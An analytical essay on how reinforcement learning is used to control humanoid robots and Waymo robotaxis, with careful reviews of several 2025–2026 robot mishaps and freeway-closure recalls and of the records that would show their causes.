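Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the American company taught its Figure 02 robot to walk. Thousands of copies of the robot trained at once in a simulator and collected years of experience in a few hours. Each copy had slightly different physical properties, and one neural network controlled them all. The simulated robots had to handle varied terrain, changes in their motors, trips, slips and shoves.

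A robot rewarded only for moving forward may learn a strange gait, like the simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips. Figure therefore rewarded its robots for matching examples of human walking, with heel strikes, toe-offs and arms that swing in time with the legs. It also rewarded them for walking at the requested speed, saving power and withstanding pushes and rough ground.

The company then ran the policy on real robots without further training. To make up for errors in the simulated motors, a separate controller on each robot measures the torque in its joints and corrects it at least about a thousand times a second. Ten robots walked using the same network, without individual adjustments.

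The simulation-to-reality gap remains, and Figure acknowledges that a policy trained in simulation is "guaranteed to work only on these simulated robots". Even that overstates the guarantee, because RL doesn't normally guarantee success in the simulator either. Figure's account is good evidence of how the policy was made, but without a count of falls or hours walked, it is weak evidence of the policy's reliability.

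### A walking policy in mid-air

Engineers may train a policy on slippery floors and with weak motors but never with the robot's feet off the ground. The policy can then make the robot move violently in the air, even if it balances the robot well on a floor.

Suppose a standing robot leans 8 degrees forward. The policy swings a leg forward, the foot lands, and the floor pushes back. If each correction halves the lean, it shrinks from 8 degrees to 4, 2 and 1. When the robot hangs from a rope, the foot has nothing to push against. Swinging the leg forward also tips the torso further forward, because turning one part of a free-hanging body turns the rest the other way. If each attempted correction adds half to the lean, it grows from 8 degrees to 12, 18, 27 and 40, and the policy answers each larger lean with a harder kick. (A real rope also pulls on the body, so the motion would be messier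 than this.)

Something like this may have happened to a Unitree H1, a 47 kg humanoid, in July 2025. *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025) describes a video in which the robot flails while hanging from a crane until the apparatus crashes down, narrowly missing the technicians. The robot belonged to REK, which develops fighting robots for people to pilot with virtual reality headsets. REK's Cix Liv later blamed human error, saying "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground."

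This is the best available account of the cause, because it comes from the people who ran the robot, blames them, and fits how a balancing policy works. But REK published no recordings from the robot to support it, and nobody has independently verified the clip. Some viewers suspected a publicity stunt, and Liv had asked people to make the video go viral to help pay for repairs. The explanation also omits how the policy was made, though RL is a common method for this kind of control.

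Another H1 had thrashed in a Chinese factory that May, also while hanging from a crane. This similarity may not point to a shared cause, because MYBOTSHOP's *H1 User Manual* lists hanging from a frame as one of two ways to start the robot (the other is sitting on a chair). If most tests begin on a frame, many failures will happen there whatever their cause.

Liv's explanation is therefore probable but not established. A simple test would be to run the same policy on a simulated H1, first with its feet on the floor and then in the air. If the robot flailed only in the air, the explanation would be much better supported. "Human error" and "gaps in training" would then both be fair descriptions, because the operator started the policy in a situation that its training hadn't covered. Engineers could prevent a repeat without retraining by blocking the policy until the legs carry most of the robot's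 weight (an H1 weighs about 460 newtons in total).

### Four humanoid incidents in 2026

*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) describes a Unitree G1 in a clown wig that spun round and kicked a child at a show in China's Xinjiang region. The child collapsed but was not seriously injured. The article's subheading says engineers described the robot as working "as intended", but it doesn't name them or their employer.

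If that description is right, the kick was part of the act, and the mistake was letting a child stand within reach. A learned policy could still have been controlling the legs. In *HuB*, Zhang et al. (2025) trained a G1 to perform a pose called Bruce Lee's Kick, and the robot stayed stable even when a football hit it hard. A policy can perform such a move using only measurements of the robot's own joints and balance, and it would then have no information about a child in front of it. More practice at kicking would make the kick steadier without teaching the policy to avoid people. A pre-programmed kick or a badly timed command from an operator would explain the video equally well.

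In August, a robot practising for the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing crashed after sprinting down a track. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it ran past the finish line at top speed, hit a padded wall, staggered backwards and fell, and that sparks flew from its hip. *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint* (Mullick, 2026) identifies it as an H1 and says it veered off course near the finish, hit equipment at the side and broke at the waist. The difference matters because failing to brake and failing to steer can have different causes. Neither account includes an explanation from Unitree or the team running the robot.

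The 2026 competition rules required robots to run autonomously. That makes an operator's mistake somewhat less likely, but practice runs may not have followed the rules, and an autonomous robot can use hand-written software. Landymore says Unitree's new "Superman" robot also failed to stop after a training run and hit an electrical box. Perhaps both robots had learned to run fast with too little practice at stopping. The space beyond the finish may also have been too short. A robot running at 10 m/s that slows by 2.5 m/s every second needs 20 m to stop, and a half-second delay in detecting the finish line or sending a stop command adds another 5 m.

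In Shaoxing on 7 September, a humanoid kicked the remote control out of its operator's hand. The operator dodged a second kick and was unhurt. The developers vaguely blamed either a feedback fault in the control system or a miscalibrated motion sensor, according to *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet RT en Español. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) attributes the robot to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and says that it was supposed to mimic human movements. It could have been using a learned policy, replaying a recorded routine or copying a person live.

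A miscalibrated sensor would be enough to cause a kick under either learned or hand-written control. If the sensor registers a 10-degree lean while the robot is upright, a balance controller may throw out a leg to stop a fall that isn't happening. Training could affect how violent the reaction is, because engineers can add sensor errors to the simulation and penalise large movements. But if the developers' explanation is correct, the original fault was in the sensor or the control system's feedback. Their "either/or" suggests they had not settled on a cause.

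Unitree's H2-X lost part of a leg at a conference in Hangzhou on 22 October, one day after the company unveiled it. *刚发布一天，宇树机器人空翻表演甩断腿* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, says the robot landed a side flip, lost its balance and fell, and its lower leg then came off at the joint. Unitree had made no public comment three days later, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). Its chief executive, Wang Xingxing, had spoken at the same conference about the industry's general difficulties with errors in robots' sensor readings and movements, especially when they touch things, but his remarks don't explain this fall.

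The technology magazine New Atlas reported that Unitree had used RL in simulation to teach the earlier H1 a backflip, so the H2-X may well have been running a learned policy. Even if it was, the fall and the broken leg need separate explanations. The policy, the floor mat or a motor that responded late could have caused a bad landing. The leg came off because the forces on it exceeded the strength of a part or its fastening. Simulators usually treat limbs as unbreakable, so unless engineers penalise hard impacts, a policy can learn a landing that would break a real leg. The joint may also have been failing already at touchdown and caused the fall.

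Viewers can't tell from a video how a robot is controlled. Free Press Journal's *'Please Use The Robot Safely & In A Friendly Manner'* notes that it was unclear whether the H2-X's launch demonstrations were autonomous, remotely operated or pre-programmed. These categories can also overlap. The developers of *H2 Whole-Body Motion Tracking Policy*, a downloadable set of controllers for Unitree's H2, provide one version that follows recorded movements and another that follows a person wearing a virtual reality headset. In both, a learned policy works out how to move the joints. The robot could therefore be following a script, or a person, and running a trained network at the same time. (The developers have tested theirs only in simulation.)

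None of these four incidents has a publicly established cause, and they are weak evidence of how often humanoids fail. The research firm IDC, quoted by 观察者网, counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Research and education, performances and government data collection accounted for 69% of them. Audiences film performances, so a kick or a fall on stage is much more likely to become known than one in a warehouse.

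### RL in Waymo's robotaxis

Waymo has published more about its training. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) states that the company uses RL to train its driving system, and that the trial and error takes place in simulation. A second system, the Critic, evaluates the driving. Waymo's large "teacher" models can't run fast enough in a car, so the company trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour.

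The cars also contribute to training after they go into service. The Critic searches records of real trips for poor driving, and Waymo generates better alternatives for the system to learn from, then tests the new version in simulation before releasing it. By this account, the robotaxis don't try random actions on the road, but their mistakes still become training material, as the safety drivers' corrections did in earlier experiments.

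A separate layer also checks each of the learned driver's proposed paths against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer a "hard backstop" and says that it itself uses techniques such as RL. Waymo considers the layer essential because engineers can't easily understand the decisions of a single network that turns camera images directly into steering.

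The driving system, simulator and Critic all build on the same model, so they could share blind spots. If that model misinterprets an unusual road closure, the car might drive into it, the simulator might represent it badly and the Critic might miss the mistake. This is a possible weakness of the design rather than a known fault.

Plus and XPENG have also worked with RL, but their accounts don't show how much it contributes to any particular driving decision. Waymo's two accounts don't show this either, since they contain no reward formula and no comparison of the system with and without RL.

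### Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway work zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, according to the technology site Neowin. In May, Waymo reviewed seven more cases in the San Francisco Bay Area, where cars had driven between the cones marking a closed lane. The company stopped freeway rides and recalled 3,871 vehicles. From 16 June it installed new software meant to detect work zones and keep the cars out, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the federal recall data.

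The problem returned after freeway service resumed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes the two events that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) singled out. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

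The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

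Waymo's overall crash record is much better than these events might suggest. Potter reports company figures of 82% fewer injury-causing crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But these figures are averages over all driving, and they leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash, such as speeding through a work zone without hitting anyone. So cars with a low crash rate can still have a dangerous fault in one rare situation.

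It is also hard to say how common the fault was. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so eleven incidents in about six weeks is a small number per mile. The share of closures that the cars handled wrongly would be more useful, but Waymo has not published how many they encountered. Eleven mistakes would be a failure rate of 1.1% if the cars encountered 1,000 closures, or 22% if they encountered 50.

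No public evidence ties the freeway incidents to RL. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator about the spring events, lists the component as Waymo's entire fifth-generation automated driving system. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* reports that engineers were still looking for the root cause when the company filed. In Phoenix, the cars didn't recognise the ramp-closure signs, according to Neowin. That failure could come from the cameras, the recognition software or an outdated map. If a car detected a closure and drove in anyway, the cause could be a reward with badly chosen weights, like those in Knox and colleagues' audit, but it could equally be a hand-written rule or the examples the system learned to imitate.

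Three cars entered the same closure on 5 November, and it is unlikely that each had a dirty camera or a faulty sensor. They more likely shared a cause, such as the same software, the same map or a confusing arrangement of cones. Cars that run copies of one policy tend to repeat each other's mistakes, whether that policy came from RL, imitation or hand-written rules.

### Records that would identify the cause

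Even if a learned policy was in control when a robot or car failed, its training may not have caused the failure, since a good policy can act on a bad sensor reading. The best evidence that training was the cause would come from ruling out other causes and then showing that changing the training changes the behaviour. The table lists the records that would help with this.

| Possible cause | Records needed |
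|---|---|
| Broken hardware | Commanded and actual joint or wheel movements, motor currents, inspection of the broken part |
| Sensor fault | Raw readings from just before the event, compared with a second sensor or video |
| Script or operator | Timed commands, and the controller that was active |
| Failure to recognise a hazard | The objects and road closures that the software detected, and the map it used |
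| Situation missing from training | The range of simulated conditions, and a replay of the event with the same policy |
| Faulty reward | The reward formula, and results from retraining with the suspect term changed |

For the H1 on its crane, the motor records would show whether the legs were carrying any weight when the policy started. For the H2-X, the first abnormal joint reading could show whether the leg failed before or after the robot lost its balance. In Shaoxing, the developers' explanation would be supported if the sensor data showed a lean that the video did not.

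Waymo would need one more comparison, because RL is only one stage of its training. Its engineers could reconstruct 100 approaches to closed lanes and run them with the policy before RL, after RL and after the transfer to the smaller model. If the policy entered 4 closures before RL and 30 afterwards, that would be strong evidence that the RL stage was at fault. If it entered 30 both times, they should look at the sensors, the map or the examples it had imitated. They would also need to find out whether the checking layer had flagged the bad paths, since it was supposed to stop the car from following them.

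Some of this information already reaches regulators. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, a filing about Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, limits the fault to software released from 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November. Investigators can use those dates to ask whether the change in August was to a reward, a map, the training data or a hand-written rule. But the dates may not cover the whole problem. Claims Journal reports that the regulator opened a new inquiry in November 2026, and that most of the school-bus violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

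Before California lets Waymo back on its freeways, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. That is a sensible condition for a driving permit, but Waymo could meet it without disclosing whether RL contributed to the failures.
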